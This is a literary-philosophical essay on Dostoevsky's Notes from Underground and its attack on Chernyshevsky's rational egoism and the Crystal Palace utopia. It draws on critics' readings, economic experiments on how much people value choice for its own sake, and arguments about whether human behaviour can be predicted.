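# Dostoevsky's Crystal Palace and the rejection of a rationally planned utopia

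## The novella, the doctrine it attacks, and whether the narrator speaks for Dostoevsky

*Notes from Underground* is a short novel that Fyodor Dostoevsky published in 1864. Its unnamed narrator, whom critics call the Underground Man, is a forty-year-old retired civil servant who lives in a wretched room on the outskirts of St Petersburg. In the first part of the book he attacks an idea then popular among Russian radicals, that science will work out what is really good for people, and that once people know it they will live together rationally and happily. He uses the Crystal Palace, the glass and iron hall of London's Great Exhibition of 1851, as his image for that future, and he rejects it. Critics of planned societies have quoted his refusal ever since, and it now appears in arguments about what advanced AI ought to do for people.

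Part One, "Underground", is a monologue in eleven short chapters. In Constance Garnett's English translation (*Notes from the Underground*, released by Project Gutenberg in 1996), the narrator introduces himself as sick, spiteful and unattractive. In chapters I to VI he describes his own condition: he thinks too much to act, cannot even get proper revenge, and takes a shameful pleasure in failing. In chapters VII to X he attacks the radicals and their palace, and in chapter XI he partly retracts all of this. Part Two, "À Propos of the Wet Snow", turns from his philosophy to his conduct at twenty-four. It describes an officer who moved him out of the way without noticing him, a dinner with old schoolfellows who despise him, and a young prostitute named Liza.

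Throughout Part One the narrator addresses some "gentlemen", believers in science and progress who laugh at him and raise objections. The gentlemen are imaginary, and in chapter XI he admits, "Of course I have myself made up all the things you say." Dostoevsky himself appears briefly outside the story, in a signed note at the start and in a closing line that calls the narrator a "paradoxalist".

Dostoevsky had once been close to the people he was attacking. In the 1840s, as the literary scholar Sarah Young recounts in *Russian thought lecture 5*, he belonged to the Petrashevsky circle, a Petersburg group that discussed socialist and democratic ideas. The authorities arrested its members, staged a mock execution, and sent Dostoevsky to a prison camp in Omsk for four years. By the time he returned to European Russia at the end of the 1850s, his politics had changed, and a younger, much more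 radical generation was leading the debate.

### Rational egoism

The leading figure of that generation was Nikolai Chernyshevsky, editor of the journal *The Contemporary*. *The Crystal Palace in Hyde Park, Sydenham, and St Petersburg* (Brown, 2024) describes how the police arrested him in July 1862 and how he talked his guards in the Peter and Paul Fortress into giving him pen and paper by promising to write only fiction. He wrote the novel *What Is to Be Done?*, which came out in 1863. Its heroine, Vera Pavlovna, escapes an oppressive family, sets up sewing cooperatives and trains as a doctor. Few people have praised the prose, but one memoirist recalled the young reading it "practically on bended knee", according to *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped* (Farrell, 2023). Readers founded workshops and communes in imitation of the heroine's, and Lenin later borrowed the title for a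 book of his own.

The novel's heroes hold a doctrine called rational egoism, which Farrell pieces together from their speeches. Its first premise is that "man is governed exclusively by the calculation of his own advantage." Someone who does wrong has therefore miscalculated by thinking that stealing or bullying would benefit him. This is why the doctor Kirsanov, one of the heroes, advises, "Be honorable, that is, calculate carefully." The doctrine also holds that people's interests agree once they calculate them correctly, because what human nature most desires includes the happiness of others. So if enlightenment spreads widely enough, a society that meets everyone's needs will follow more or less by itself.

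The political argument depends on the claim that people's interests agree. A thief who steals for gain and learns to calculate his interests correctly will stop only if honest work benefits him more overall. If it doesn't, enlightenment will only teach him to steal more carefully. Chernyshevsky's heroes never face this problem because they happen to enjoy doing good.

The doctrine contains another tension. The philosopher James Scanlan's *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky's Notes from Underground* (1999) gives the most careful account of the book as an argument. *Dostoevsky, Nietzsche, and Ayn Rand's Moral Triad* (1999), a summary of that article by the Atlas Society, an organisation devoted to Rand's philosophy, describes his distinction between two kinds of egoism. Psychological egoism is the thesis that people necessarily pursue what they believe to be in their interest, and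 normative egoism is the thesis that they ought to. The radicals held both, though an "ought" seems to presuppose a free will that their determinism ruled out, and on Scanlan's account they never resolved this.

This may be less of a problem than it sounds. If people act on what they *believe* is good for them, a persuasive novel can correct a mistaken belief and so change what they do, whether or not they have free will. Blame is harder to justify, because if a man could not have acted otherwise, it isn't obvious what there is to resent or forgive. The Underground Man is stuck on this problem when the book opens.

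In chapter VII, the narrator states his opponents' position fairly enough, asking who first announced that "man only does nasty things because he does not know his own interests". He then mocks it, saying that people have knowingly acted against their interests throughout history. He adds that every list of those interests omits the one people care about most, independent choice, which he calls the "most advantageous advantage".

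### The palace in the dream

The Crystal Palace was a real building that Joseph Paxton designed for Hyde Park. Its owners later moved it to Sydenham Hill in south London, where it stood until a fire destroyed it in 1936 (Young 2015, *The Crystal Palace*). Chernyshevsky was an early enthusiast. *The Crystal Palace in Russian Literature (1)* (Young 2010) describes his forty-page article of July 1854, half of it on the reopening at Sydenham, which he compiled from European journals without having seen the building. He reported that no one had spoken against the palace or its idea, although John Ruskin had. He spent five days in London in 1859, but almost nothing is known about what he did there, so it is unclear whether he ever visited the palace.

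In the novel, the building reappears in the chapter *Viéra Pavlovna's Fourth Dream*. A vast house stands among grain fields and orchards near the river Oka, and the only thing like it in the present is the palace at Sydenham. Its iron and glass shell encloses a second house with stone walls, huge windows and aluminium furniture. Machines do most of the harvesting while the workers sing under a moving awning. A thousand or more people dine together, and the ordinary dinner is free, though anyone who wants something better pays extra. In the evening people dance by electric light, and in autumn nearly everybody leaves for similar palaces in an irrigated desert in the south.

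Very little of Vera's dream is about planning, though it sounds like the planned paradise that the Underground Man detests. In most of it, a goddess shows Vera the history of women's subjection, from the slave wife of the nomad to the lady whom the knight worships only until he possesses her. When asked to describe herself in one word, the goddess answers "Equal Rights". Young concludes in *The Crystal Palace in Russian Literature (2)* that the building in Chernyshevsky's novel chiefly expresses sexual equality and has little to do with rational egoism. The talk of human life "calculated with mathematical precision" comes from Chernyshevsky's 1860 essay, *The Anthropological Principle in Philosophy*. On this account, Dostoevsky combined that idea of calculation with the glass building, left out the theme of women's equality, and made the Crystal Palace the symbol of rationalist utopia that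 readers now take it to be.

The text of the dream mostly supports Young. When Vera asks about people who would rather live in cities, her guide answers, "Who is to interfere? Let everybody live as he pleases." Ninety-nine in a hundred still choose the palaces, because life there is more pleasant and more profitable. The Russian for "more profitable", *vygodnee*, shares its root with the word that Garnett translates as "advantage" in the Underground Man's tirades. So rational egoism does appear in the account of the palace, but only briefly, as the reason nearly everyone chooses to live there.

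The dream contains no compulsion. Residents may dine alone, winter in the snow or go and live in the equivalent of Petersburg. In the Underground Man's palace, by contrast, nobody can even stick out a tongue on the sly (chapter X). He is probably being unfair to Chernyshevsky, but he probably also doesn't care about a choice that ninety-nine people in a hundred make in the same predictable way.

### Dostoevsky in London

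Dostoevsky disliked the palace before he read about it in Chernyshevsky. He spent eight days in London in 1862 and published his impressions the following February in *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions*, a travel book, before *What Is to Be Done?* appeared. It is uncertain which building frightened him. According to Brown, he definitely visited the World Exhibition of 1862 in South Kensington, held in a new hall with two enormous glass domes, but nobody can show that he went to the Crystal Palace in Sydenham. Dostoevsky mentions the Crystal Palace and the exhibition side by side and reacts to both in the same way.

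Dostoevsky reacts with something close to religious dread. In the chapter titled "Baal", after the false god of the Old Testament, he describes a "terrible force" that has gathered people from the whole earth "into a single herd", in the translation Young quotes. They stream in quietly, with one thought. He asks whether this is the ideal already achieved, and whether people will now have to accept it as the full truth and fall silent. It reminds him of Babylon and the Apocalypse, and he thinks it would take great spiritual resistance not to bow down. Young points out that this reverses the 1854 article. Chernyshevsky was delighted that no one had spoken against the palace, while Dostoevsky thought the worst thing about it was that perhaps no one would.

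*Winter Notes* also offers an alternative, which the Underground Man never does. Farrell draws attention to its ideal of brotherhood, in which each person makes a "voluntary, absolutely conscious, completely unforced" sacrifice of himself for the sake of all. Dostoevsky cheerfully asks whether this isn't a utopia too. The ideal is very far from the Underground Man's caprice, but Dostoevsky and his character fear the same finality in the Crystal Palace.

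### Whose arguments are they?

How much of the tirade Dostoevsky himself believes matters because publishers have often reprinted Part One by itself, and Brown observes that this makes it easier to present the narrator as a hero of existentialism.

Joseph Frank, later Dostoevsky's biographer, first argued in *Nihilism and Notes from the Underground* (1961) that the book is satire. As Scanlan summarises the mature version of this reading, the Underground Man accepts the radicals' premises intellectually, including their denial of free will, but the rest of him can't live with them. If someone slaps him, he can't forgive the man, who perhaps acted from the laws of nature, because "one cannot forgive the laws of nature". He can't forget the slap either, because it is still insulting (chapter II). Revenge requires a culprit, and when he looks for one his anger undergoes "chemical disintegration"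 (chapter V). On Frank's reading, the narrator parodies the radicals' doctrine by showing what a person would be like who really believed what Chernyshevsky's cheerful heroes say they believe.

The satirical reading works very well for the first six chapters, and it has support later on too. At the start of chapter VIII the narrator is about to remark that "the devil only knows what choice depends on" when he remembers the teaching of science, takes fright and stops himself, as a man who half believes his opponents would. But the reading has trouble with much of chapters VII to X, where he asks the radicals for their evidence and gives some of his own. In chapter IX he asks how they know that human inclinations need reforming at all, and objects, "So far, you know, this is only your supposition." Even if that is a bad argument, he is asking for grounds rather than crying out in pain.

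Scanlan builds on this. He remarks that someone who rejects what a doctrine implies should logically reject the doctrine too, and that the Underground Man does at times condemn the premises outright. In the longer extracts that the Atlas Society quotes, he hypothesises that Dostoevsky wanted to answer Chernyshevsky's "sham egoists", who always end up doing good, with a real one who is selfish, repellent and believable. This egoist denies both that the radicals know people's true interests and that those interests harmonise.

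Scanlan finds evidence that Dostoevsky shared some of this in *Notes from the House of the Dead* (1861), the fictionalised account of the prison camp. In it, a convict who has behaved quietly will suddenly run wild, doing himself terrible harm, out of a craving "to assert his crushed person". So Dostoevsky thought he had seen people harm themselves to prove they have a will, and did not invent the claim for his narrator. Farrell goes further and calls the arguments against utopia "Dostoevsky's own".

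The Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin was more interested in how the narrator talks. Everything the narrator says either answers someone or tries to evade an answer he expects, and the exchange can't end. Bakhtin calls this an "inescapable perpetuum mobile" (quoted in Farrell). Young finds the same pattern at the dinner in Part Two, where the narrator paces from eight o'clock until eleven, stamping his boots, to show his old schoolfellows that he can do without them, though he needs them to notice that he is ignoring them. Bakhtin's description is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the narrator's retorts are any good, because people sometimes say true things in order to have the last word.

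In a signed note, Dostoevsky says that the diary and its author are imaginary, but that such persons "positively must" exist in Russian society, given the circumstances that formed it, and that this one represents "a generation still living". The note presents the narrator as a symptom of his society, which fits Frank's reading. It fits Scanlan's almost as well, since a genuine Russian egoist would also be a social type. The note also leaves open whether the narrator is right, because explaining how a man came by his opinions does not refute them.

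In chapter XI, the narrator swears that he doesn't believe one word he has written, then adds that perhaps he does believe it, and suspects himself of "lying like a cobbler". Readers can't take this as a plain retraction, because he is no more reliable when he disowns his views than when he states them. In chapter I, he had already confessed to lying about having been a spiteful official, and said that he lied from spite. But chapter XI does rule out reading Part One as a manifesto, because in it he says that the underground is not better after all, and that he thirsts for "something different, quite different", which he cannot find.

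The Liza episode does more damage. After the dinner he follows the others to a brothel and spends the night with her, then lectures her on the degradation and early death ahead of her, until she is weeping into the pillow. He gives her his address. When she comes to him a few days later, wanting to get away from the place for good, he tells her that he had been laughing at her and that what he had wanted was power. She sees that he is unhappy and puts her arms round him. He takes her to bed as a kind of revenge and afterwards pushes a five-rouble note into her hand. (Rescuing girls from prostitution is what Chernyshevsky's young men do, so contemporaries would have seen the joke, such as it is.)

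If acting against one's own interest preserves a person's individuality, the narrator should be asserting his most strongly here, where he throws away the only love anyone offers him and gains nothing. But he calls the cruelty "completely a product of the brain, of books", and Young argues that by this stage his perversity has become compulsory, so that he can act only in the self-damaging way. Martinsen (2013) thinks Scanlan is right about the arguments but, in *Ingratitude and the Underground*, reads the scene as Dostoevsky's case against the man who makes them. The narrator can't receive a kindness without feeling that he has lost a contest. On the last page he even predicts that people with more independence would be "begging to be under control again at once", which is hard to reconcile with his claim in chapter VII that independent choice is what everyone wants.

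Liza leaves the money on the narrator's table, although she is poor and in a desperate position, and by any ordinary list of advantages should have kept it. Her refusal is a convincing example of someone giving up a benefit for something that matters more to her, though the narrator doesn't use it as one. She isn't acting on a whim, and seems to be protecting her dignity. Her choice lends some support to the premise that people's interests go beyond prosperity, but it doesn't support his praise of sheer wilfulness.

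The last piece of evidence is a letter of 26 March 1864 from Dostoevsky to his brother Mikhail. He complains that the "swinish censors" let the mockery and the occasional blasphemy stand but cut the place "where I deduced from all of that the need for faith and Christ". Farrell notes that Dostoevsky writes "I", which makes the deduction his own, and connects the lost passage with the narrator's plea in chapter X, "give me another ideal". The wording fits Scanlan's reading better than Frank's, since nobody deduces a need for faith from premises he regards as merely a parody. It also means that the Underground Man does not reach the conclusion Dostoevsky intended. However, the passage has not survived, and Young warns against making too much of it, because Dostoevsky wrote the rest of the book knowing that it had been cut.

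Even so, the letter and *Winter Notes* together make it fairly clear how Dostoevsky could hold the narrator's arguments and still despise him. Dostoevsky admired self-sacrifice only when it was freely chosen. A planner who calculated that people ought to sacrifice themselves for one another, and arranged society so that they did, would have destroyed the sacrifice he was trying to produce. Dostoevsky therefore needed people to be free to refuse the palace, as his narrator does, though he hoped they would use that freedom better than the narrator does with Liza.

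## The argument that every list of human interests leaves out choice

In chapter VII the Underground Man complains that the planners have taken their "register of human advantages" from statistical averages and economic formulas. The items he mentions are "prosperity, wealth, freedom, peace". He agrees that anyone who openly opposed the whole list would be a madman, but he thinks that almost everybody does something of the kind now and then, for the sake of an advantage that the planners have missed. He never sets the argument out in order, and he interrupts it to talk about Cleopatra and the Colossus of Rhodes. Put together from chapter VII and the middle of chapter VIII, it runs roughly like this:

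1. People sometimes knowingly act against every advantage on the list.
2. They do it for the sake of independent choice, which they value above everything on the list.
3. A planner can't simply add choice to the list, because enforcing the list takes choice away.
4. So no list that a planner enforces gives people what they most want.

### Do people knowingly act against their interests?

The narrator reports the universal claim of rational egoism as "not one man can, consciously, act against his own interests". If there is even one exception, he says, "the whole principle falls into dust".

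In chapter VIII the narrator gives the gentlemen a reply: "Our choice is usually mistaken from a false view of our advantage." On this view, someone who chooses nonsense has mistaken it for a short cut to something he wants, and will stop when he learns better. This would explain much of the narrator's evidence. He points to the wars of his century, from Napoleon to Schleswig-Holstein, in which blood flows "as though it were champagne". But governments that start wars generally expect to win them, and the soldiers may have had no say. The wars are fair evidence against the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, whom the narrator mocks for thinking that civilisation makes people gentler, but they don't show that anyone fought knowing he would lose by it.

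The Underground Man also describes a friend who eloquently explains what reason requires and within a quarter of an hour does the opposite, because of "something inside him which is stronger than all his interests". This example supports his argument more closely, since the friend plainly knows better. But the friend's behavior sounds like weakness of will, and a man who gives in to an impulse isn't necessarily defending anything.

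The narrator is his own best example. In chapter I he has a bad liver and refuses to see a doctor, out of spite. "I know better than anyone that by all this I am only injuring myself," he says, so a planner has no false belief to correct. Most people have met someone like this. The first premise is probably true, and it is enough to refute the universal claim. It is a much weaker objection to a planner who assumes only that most people look after themselves most of the time and treats the rest as exceptions.

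### Do they do it for the sake of choice?

The second premise is harder to defend, because acting against the listed interests shows only that the list is incomplete, not which interest is missing. The narrator says he avoids the doctor out of spite. Liza leaves the five roubles on the table to keep her dignity, and other people ruin their health for love or religion. Someone could accept all these examples, add "dignity" or "loyalty" to the list, and still deny that choice has any special place.

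In chapter VIII the Underground Man offers a positive argument for valuing choice. He says that reason serves only one part of a person, whereas the will is "a manifestation of the whole life", impulses included. He puts his capacity for reasoning at about a twentieth of his capacity for life, so a man who wanted only what reason approved would leave most of himself unused. A stupid choice can therefore be worth making, because it preserves "our personality, our individuality". He seems to value "the right to desire for himself even what is very stupid" more than the stupid thing itself.

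This is a reasonable argument that choice matters, but it doesn't show that choice matters more than peace or health. Even if reasoning is a small part of life, it doesn't follow that exercising the other parts is worth any sacrifice.

The narrator himself also raises a problem with the word "advantage". He announces a "most advantageous advantage" for which people will sacrifice all the others, then imagines the gentlemen answering, "Yes, but it's advantage all the same." If choice is an advantage, then a man who gives up his comfort for it is still pursuing his advantage, and Chernyshevsky was right. In *An Analysis of Freedom and Rational Egoism in Notes From Underground*, a student philosophy essay, Hannon remarks that the book constantly shifts between senses of "advantage", "benefit" and "self-interest".

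The narrator insists that he is not playing on words, and adds that this advantage "breaks down all our classifications". He could give a better reply by separating two meanings of "advantage". If it means whatever a person ends up choosing, then everyone pursues his advantage, but only by definition. This would be equally true of saints and arsonists, and nobody could use it to decide what to put in a palace. If it means prosperity, peace and the other listed goods, a planner can use the doctrine to decide what to build, but the man with the bad liver refutes it. The radicals need a doctrine that is both certain and informative, and neither meaning gives them one.

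The same reply works against him. He says that choice "can, of course, if it chooses, be in agreement with reason", so a man exercises independent choice whether he refuses the palace or gladly moves in. If both count as evidence that people want independent choice above all, his thesis is as empty as the one he is attacking. To give it content, someone would have to find people who give up something definite in order to choose and gain nothing else by choosing.

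The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to design better societies through a science of conditioning, attacked the premise on other grounds. His essay *Freedom and the Control of Men* (1955–56) responds to the narrator's boast in chapter VIII that man would wreck his own happiness, or even go mad, to prove that he is not a piano-key. Skinner accepts that a few people may behave like this, but he regards it as a neurotic reaction to badly exercised control and denies that people in general respond to control this way.

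Skinner has a point about the psychology. The narrator claims that "man everywhere and at all times" has preferred to act as he chose, and he supports this mainly with his own case and a quick survey of history. People resent threats and punishments far more than they resent pleasant surroundings that steer them. But Skinner's answer mostly concerns whether people would rebel, and they could lose something without rebelling. The narrator had already imagined a version of the plan, in which the gentlemen tell him that no one is touching his free will and that they only want it to coincide "of itself" with his normal interests. He finds this worse than open compulsion. Skinner would need to argue that a person whose wishes someone else has arranged lacks nothing worth having, and the rarity of revolts doesn't establish that.

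### Can a planner put choice on the list?

The narrator contradicts himself about whether this advantage can be listed. He first says that the planners need only "add it to the list", and in the next sentence he says that it has no place in any list. "Freedom" was also on the list already. He explains that the planners don't count it "in the form in which it should be taken". He presumably means that they treat freedom as one good among several, to be supplied in a suitable quantity, while he sees it as a person's power to reject everything the planners offer.

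The third premise is right about one kind of planner. Suppose someone works out the best life for you, gives full weight to your love of choosing, and then makes you live that life. You haven't chosen anything, so the life doesn't satisfy the love of choosing that the calculation included. But a planner can also secure the conditions for choosing and let people make the choice themselves, as Chernyshevsky's dream does when it lets them live where they please. The conclusion therefore applies only to lists that somebody enforces, and how much it rules out depends on how much a planner has to enforce.

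To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a person has three options, and choosing for themselves adds 5 to the value of whichever one they pick.

| Option | Value if the planner imposes it | Value if the person chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 11 |
| C | −20 | −15 |

A planner who ignores choice will impose A, which scores 10, but one who counts it will see that the person does better by freely choosing B, which then scores 11 even though it is the worse option in itself. So a maximizer (a planner who wants only the highest total) can put choice on the list without contradiction, and will often let people make mediocre decisions. But the extra 5 for choosing freely falls far short of making up for how bad C is, so the maximizer will take C away and let the person choose between A and B.

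The Underground Man would object, because he wants "not to be bound by an obligation to desire only what is sensible", and someone who may choose only among sensible options is bound in that way. Suppose he is right and removing C eliminates the extra 5. Removing C then yields 10, assuming the person takes A. Leaving it open yields 15 if the person takes A and −15 if the person takes C, so it is the better bet if the chance of C is below one in six. If C were worth −2,000, that chance would have to be below about one in 400. Even on the narrator's own understanding of choice, a maximizing planner would therefore allow some dangerous freedoms and forbid others, depending on the odds and the damage.

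He can avoid this only by denying that choice can be given a number at all. Scanlan, quoted by Hannon, reads him that way: "Freedom cannot be assigned a relative weight in a system of ranked advantages". On this reading, people will give up any other goods for freedom if they must, so no value of C, however terrible, would justify taking it away.

Chapter VII supports this argument well. The narrator says a man will act against "reason, honour, peace, prosperity" for the one advantage that is "dearer to him than all". But he hedges more than his tone suggests. The advantage is dearer to "almost every man", a stupid choice may be the best thing for us "especially in certain cases", and there is "one case, one only" in which a man purposely desires what injures him. The narrator also says that man will prove he is no piano-key even if it takes cannibalism, but the victim would presumably choose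 otherwise. If choice overrides every other consideration, it is unclear whose choice should give way.

The value of choice more plausibly lies between a fixed bonus of 5 and an absolute priority. People who have plenty of water will pay very little for another glass, but people who have none will pay nearly everything they own. Similarly, any single decision might be worth a modest amount, while losing all of one's decisions for good might be worse than almost anything a planner could offer in return. This fits his phrase about the "one case", since he fears a world with no room left for caprice. If so, measuring the value of choice one decision at a time might not show how bad it would be to lose all of them.

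### What people give up to keep a decision

For over a decade, economists have measured how much people value choice for its own sake. People usually want to decide for themselves because they expect a better result, which is consistent with Chernyshevsky's view. So an experimenter has to remove that motive and see whether people still want to choose.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz developed a way to measure whether people value making a decision apart from the money it brings them. A participant could keep control of a decision about a project, which affected both players' earnings, or hand it to a second player. The experimenters first found the terms on which the participant was just willing to hand it over. They then turned keeping control and giving it up into two lotteries with the same payments and chances as the original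 situations, and asked what each lottery was worth to the participant. If people cared only about the money, the two lotteries should have been worth the same to them. Most participants put a higher value on the lottery that matched giving up control, so they had been sacrificing money to stay in charge. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter repeated the experiment in *The intrinsic value of decision rights* (2023) and got very similar results for individuals. They also tested teams and found no overall difference between teams and individuals.

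Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler set-up in which participants could bet either that they themselves would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Participants also estimated how likely each was to be correct, so that the experimenters could allow for people who thought themselves cleverer. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had wanted only to maximise their expected earnings. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant would give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control. However, a bet on oneself may express pride or loyalty as much as a love of choosing, and the control in this experiment was over one's own performance in a quiz.

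The newest and cleanest test is Freundt, Herz and Kopp's *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), an online experiment with 1,422 people. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. In every choice, one lottery paid 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 with a 75% chance. The other paid 600 or a larger prize with equal chances, and a computer adjusted the larger prize until the participant seemed not to mind which lottery they got. Participants could then pay to pick one of the two matched lotteries themselves, or let an anonymous stranger pick for them. The stranger received a fixed payment and so had nothing to gain from the decision. Since participants seemed to value the two lotteries equally, the only thing they could gain by picking was the choice itself.

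On average, people gave up 5% of the lottery's expected value to choose for themselves instead of having the stranger decide. Among the participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, giving up 14% on average. Another 19.1% would pay nothing, and the remaining 27.1% would pay about 9% on average to have the stranger decide. The overall average was similar, at 5.6%, among the half of the sample whose earlier answers had been highly consistent, so inconsistent answers don't explain the result.

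These people knowingly gave up a listed advantage, money, to make a choice that could not improve their prospects. This is a small example of the Underground Man's second premise, and much better evidence for it than his examples of his friend and his liver. The people who paid to avoid choosing count against his claim that everyone, "whoever he may be", wants independent choice. He could answer that they freely chose to delegate, but then he would again be counting every possible result in his favour.

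Choice also looks much more like a finite weight than an overriding one in these results. To estimate that weight, Freundt and colleagues assume that choosing for oneself adds a fixed amount to the value of the outcome, like the 5 in the table. The highest price they tried was 600 points, more than a third of the lotteries' average value. Anyone who valued choice above everything else would have paid it, but even the people who wanted to choose would on average pay far less.

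It is less clear what they were paying for. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss, the average premium fell by half, which suggests that part of it came from not wanting another person to decide. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to separate the motives in France and Japan, partly by replacing the other person with a computer program. They found that only a desire for self-reliance mattered significantly, not a desire for independence from others or power over them. The two results don't fit together well, though the tasks were different. The Underground Man talks as if self-reliance and independence from others were the same motive, and rages against the laws of nature and the gentlemen alike. Freundt and colleagues also say they can't rule out a simpler explanation, that some people dislike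 leaving a result to chance.

Surveys across countries only moderately support the narrator's claim that people "everywhere and at all times" prefer to act as they choose. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured this preference in general-population samples from nine countries and found it widespread, but with stark differences between countries. Within a country, it was stronger in people who placed a high value on self-reliance and personal identity. *Freedom counts* (2025) reports a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries who compared sets of options as spectators. The overwhelming majority gave freedom some value in itself. Most judged how free a set was by the number of options in it, a standard that a generous planner could easily meet and that the narrator would probably reject.

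All of this concerns small stakes. In the 2026 experiment ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average participant gave up well under ten pence. Participants still ran their own lives outside the experiment. If choice is like water, they were buying one more glass when they already had a full jug, so we would expect them to pay little. Nobody took a decision away from them against their will or offered them a comfortable life on condition that they never made another decision. Nor did they have to choose between freedom and serious harm, as the person tempted by option C does.

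The stranger was also a poor stand-in for a planner, because he had no reason to know better than they did. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) that comes closer. Participants were unwilling to rely on algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they could, but became willing once they could have a small effect on the predictions. It seems that people do resist a better judge, as the Underground Man would expect, but these participants accepted one when they were given a very small say.

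## Two objections to "twice two makes four": being predicted and having nothing left to seek

In chapter VII, Dostoevsky's gentlemen look forward to a science that will list in advance everything anyone is going to do. The narrator calls such certainty "twice two makes four". He first uses the phrase in chapter III for the laws of nature, which he compares to a stone wall that he can't knock down but won't be reconciled to. In chapter IX, he instead uses it for the point at which people have found what they were looking for and have nothing left to do.

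Either complaint can apply without the other. Somebody could write down everything an explorer will do on her next expedition and lock the paper in a drawer, and she would still have plenty to look for. A society could also meet all its members' needs without anyone being able to predict what they will do. The narrator treats the complaints as one because in his Crystal Palace people's actions are predicted and they have nothing left to seek. Epoché Magazine (2025) mentions the novella's reputation as an assault on determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The novella mostly fails as an attack on determinism, but parts of it work well against a planner.

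### The tables and the piano-key

In chapter VII, the gentlemen expect man to learn from science that he never had a will of his own and is "something of the nature of a piano-key". Once scientists know the laws that move him, they will tabulate all human actions "like tables of logarithms up to 108,000" and publish encyclopaedias so complete that there will be "no more incidents or adventures in the world". The gentlemen like this prospect partly because nobody will have to answer for what he does.

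Chapter VIII adds a formula for desires, which would give the causes of every whim. The narrator thinks that people who had this formula would immediately stop desiring anything, "For who would want to choose by rule?" This seems wrong, since a doctor who knows exactly how hunger works still wants to eat. People would also still have to decide what to do, even after reading in the index what they would choose. Ismael (2019) remarks in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that you can't settle what to do by waiting to see what you will decide, because there is nothing to see until you decide.

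The narrator adds that even if science proved to man that he was a piano-key, he would "purposely do something perverse" just to make his point. If the gentlemen answer that they can calculate the perversity too, the narrator replies that man would "purposely go mad in order to be rid of reason".

### A man who always does the opposite

Suppose the Underground Man comes to a fork in the road every morning and has vowed to do the opposite of whatever the gentlemen announce he will do. If they announce "left," he goes right, and vice versa, so their announcements never come true. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) expresses this kind of case in two lines of algebra. The prediction P succeeds only if it equals the action A. But the man's spite makes A equal to not-P, so the gentlemen need a P that equals not-P, which is impossible. Studying him more closely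 won't help, because their failure isn't caused by a lack of facts about him.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls such a person "contrapredictive" and offers himself as an example. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and tells him, and Scriven turns it the other way. Repeating the game counters the objection that an all-knowing predictor would have made a prediction Scriven could not defy. There are only two possible predictions, so even an ignorant guesser has an even chance each round of making the same one as the all-knowing predictor. After ten rounds, the chance that he has missed it every time is about one in a thousand, yet Scriven has defied him every time.

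So the narrator is right that people can do this. Unfortunately for him, a box can do it too. Ismael describes one with a red light and a green light, which flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green" and green when someone feeds it "red". An engineer could build it from ordinary parts that obey ordinary laws. The narrator's vow is therefore perfectly coherent. A creature whose every movement had a cause could still defy every prediction it heard. But he wants his defiance to "convince himself that he is a man and not a piano-key", and for that it is useless, since a suitably wired piano-key would behave in the same way. (If Frank is right that the narrator already half believes in determinism, this may be why he sounds so desperate.)

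The gentlemen can also keep their predictions to themselves. Suppose one of them announces "right", while a colleague who knows about the announcement and the vow writes "left" on a slip of paper and seals it. The man goes left, as the colleague predicted. Rummens and Cuypers make the same point with an imaginary observer outside the universe, whose predictions can't affect anything in it. That observer can work out both what the gentlemen will announce and how the man will defy them. The obstacle arises only for a predictor whose prediction helps to cause the act. The encyclopaedias of chapter VII are easy to defy out of spite because anyone can look himself up in them. A planner who kept the index secret would have much less trouble.

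Scriven thought that keeping a prediction secret would not always be enough. If the man has all the predictor's information and can calculate well enough, he can work out the prediction for himself and then defy it. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that this proof tacitly assumes both can finish their calculations, and they saw no reason to think that both could. Each has to calculate what the other will calculate, so the more work either does, the more the other has to do. Against any particular man, a predictor with enough computing power can in principle finish while the man is still working, and a government would probably have enough to do this against Dostoevsky's retired civil servant.

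Defying predictions out of spite also makes him easy to steer. A planner who wants him to go left can announce that he will go right. If he suspects the trick, he has to guess which announcements are sincere, and a planner who knows how he guesses can allow for that too.

### Forecasts in percentages

The gentlemen might instead predict only that he will go left with probability p. Suppose he responds by going left with probability 1 − p. If they say 90%, he goes left 10% of the time, and the forecast is badly wrong. But if they say 50%, he goes left 50% of the time, and the forecast is exactly right. Scriven claims that a contrapredictive person can falsify any forecast of r% by acting that way (100 − r)% of the time, but overlooks the case where r is 50.

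This is a small instance of a result that the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, published in 1954. According to Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), they showed that some public forecast will come true so long as people's response to forecasts stays within bounds and changes continuously, without sudden jumps. The Underground Man could escape prediction if his response did jump. Suppose he always goes right when the announced chance of "left" is one half or more, and always goes left when it is less. Then every announcement is wrong, because 50% or more sends him right for certain and anything lower sends him left for certain. Scriven makes the same objection to Simon about elections, where a forecast that a candidate will just win may lead some supporters to switch sides. But following this rule makes the Underground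 Man completely steerable again, because each announcement determines what he does.

He can avoid being steered by ignoring the gentlemen and tossing a coin. Scriven recommends something like this to anyone who doesn't want to be predictable. Nobody can then predict his choice better than they can predict the coin. But the forecast that he has a 50% chance of going left will still be correct, and for many purposes that is enough for a planner. If a thousand such men toss their coins separately, between about 470 and 530 of them will take the left-hand road on most mornings, so the planner can build it to the right width.

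Using a coin also defeats his purpose. He vowed to be perverse to show that his acts come from his own will, and an act decided by a coin toss doesn't show this. Going mad has the same drawback. A man who goes mad on purpose has made one last choice, but it is hard to see why what he does afterwards should count as his own.

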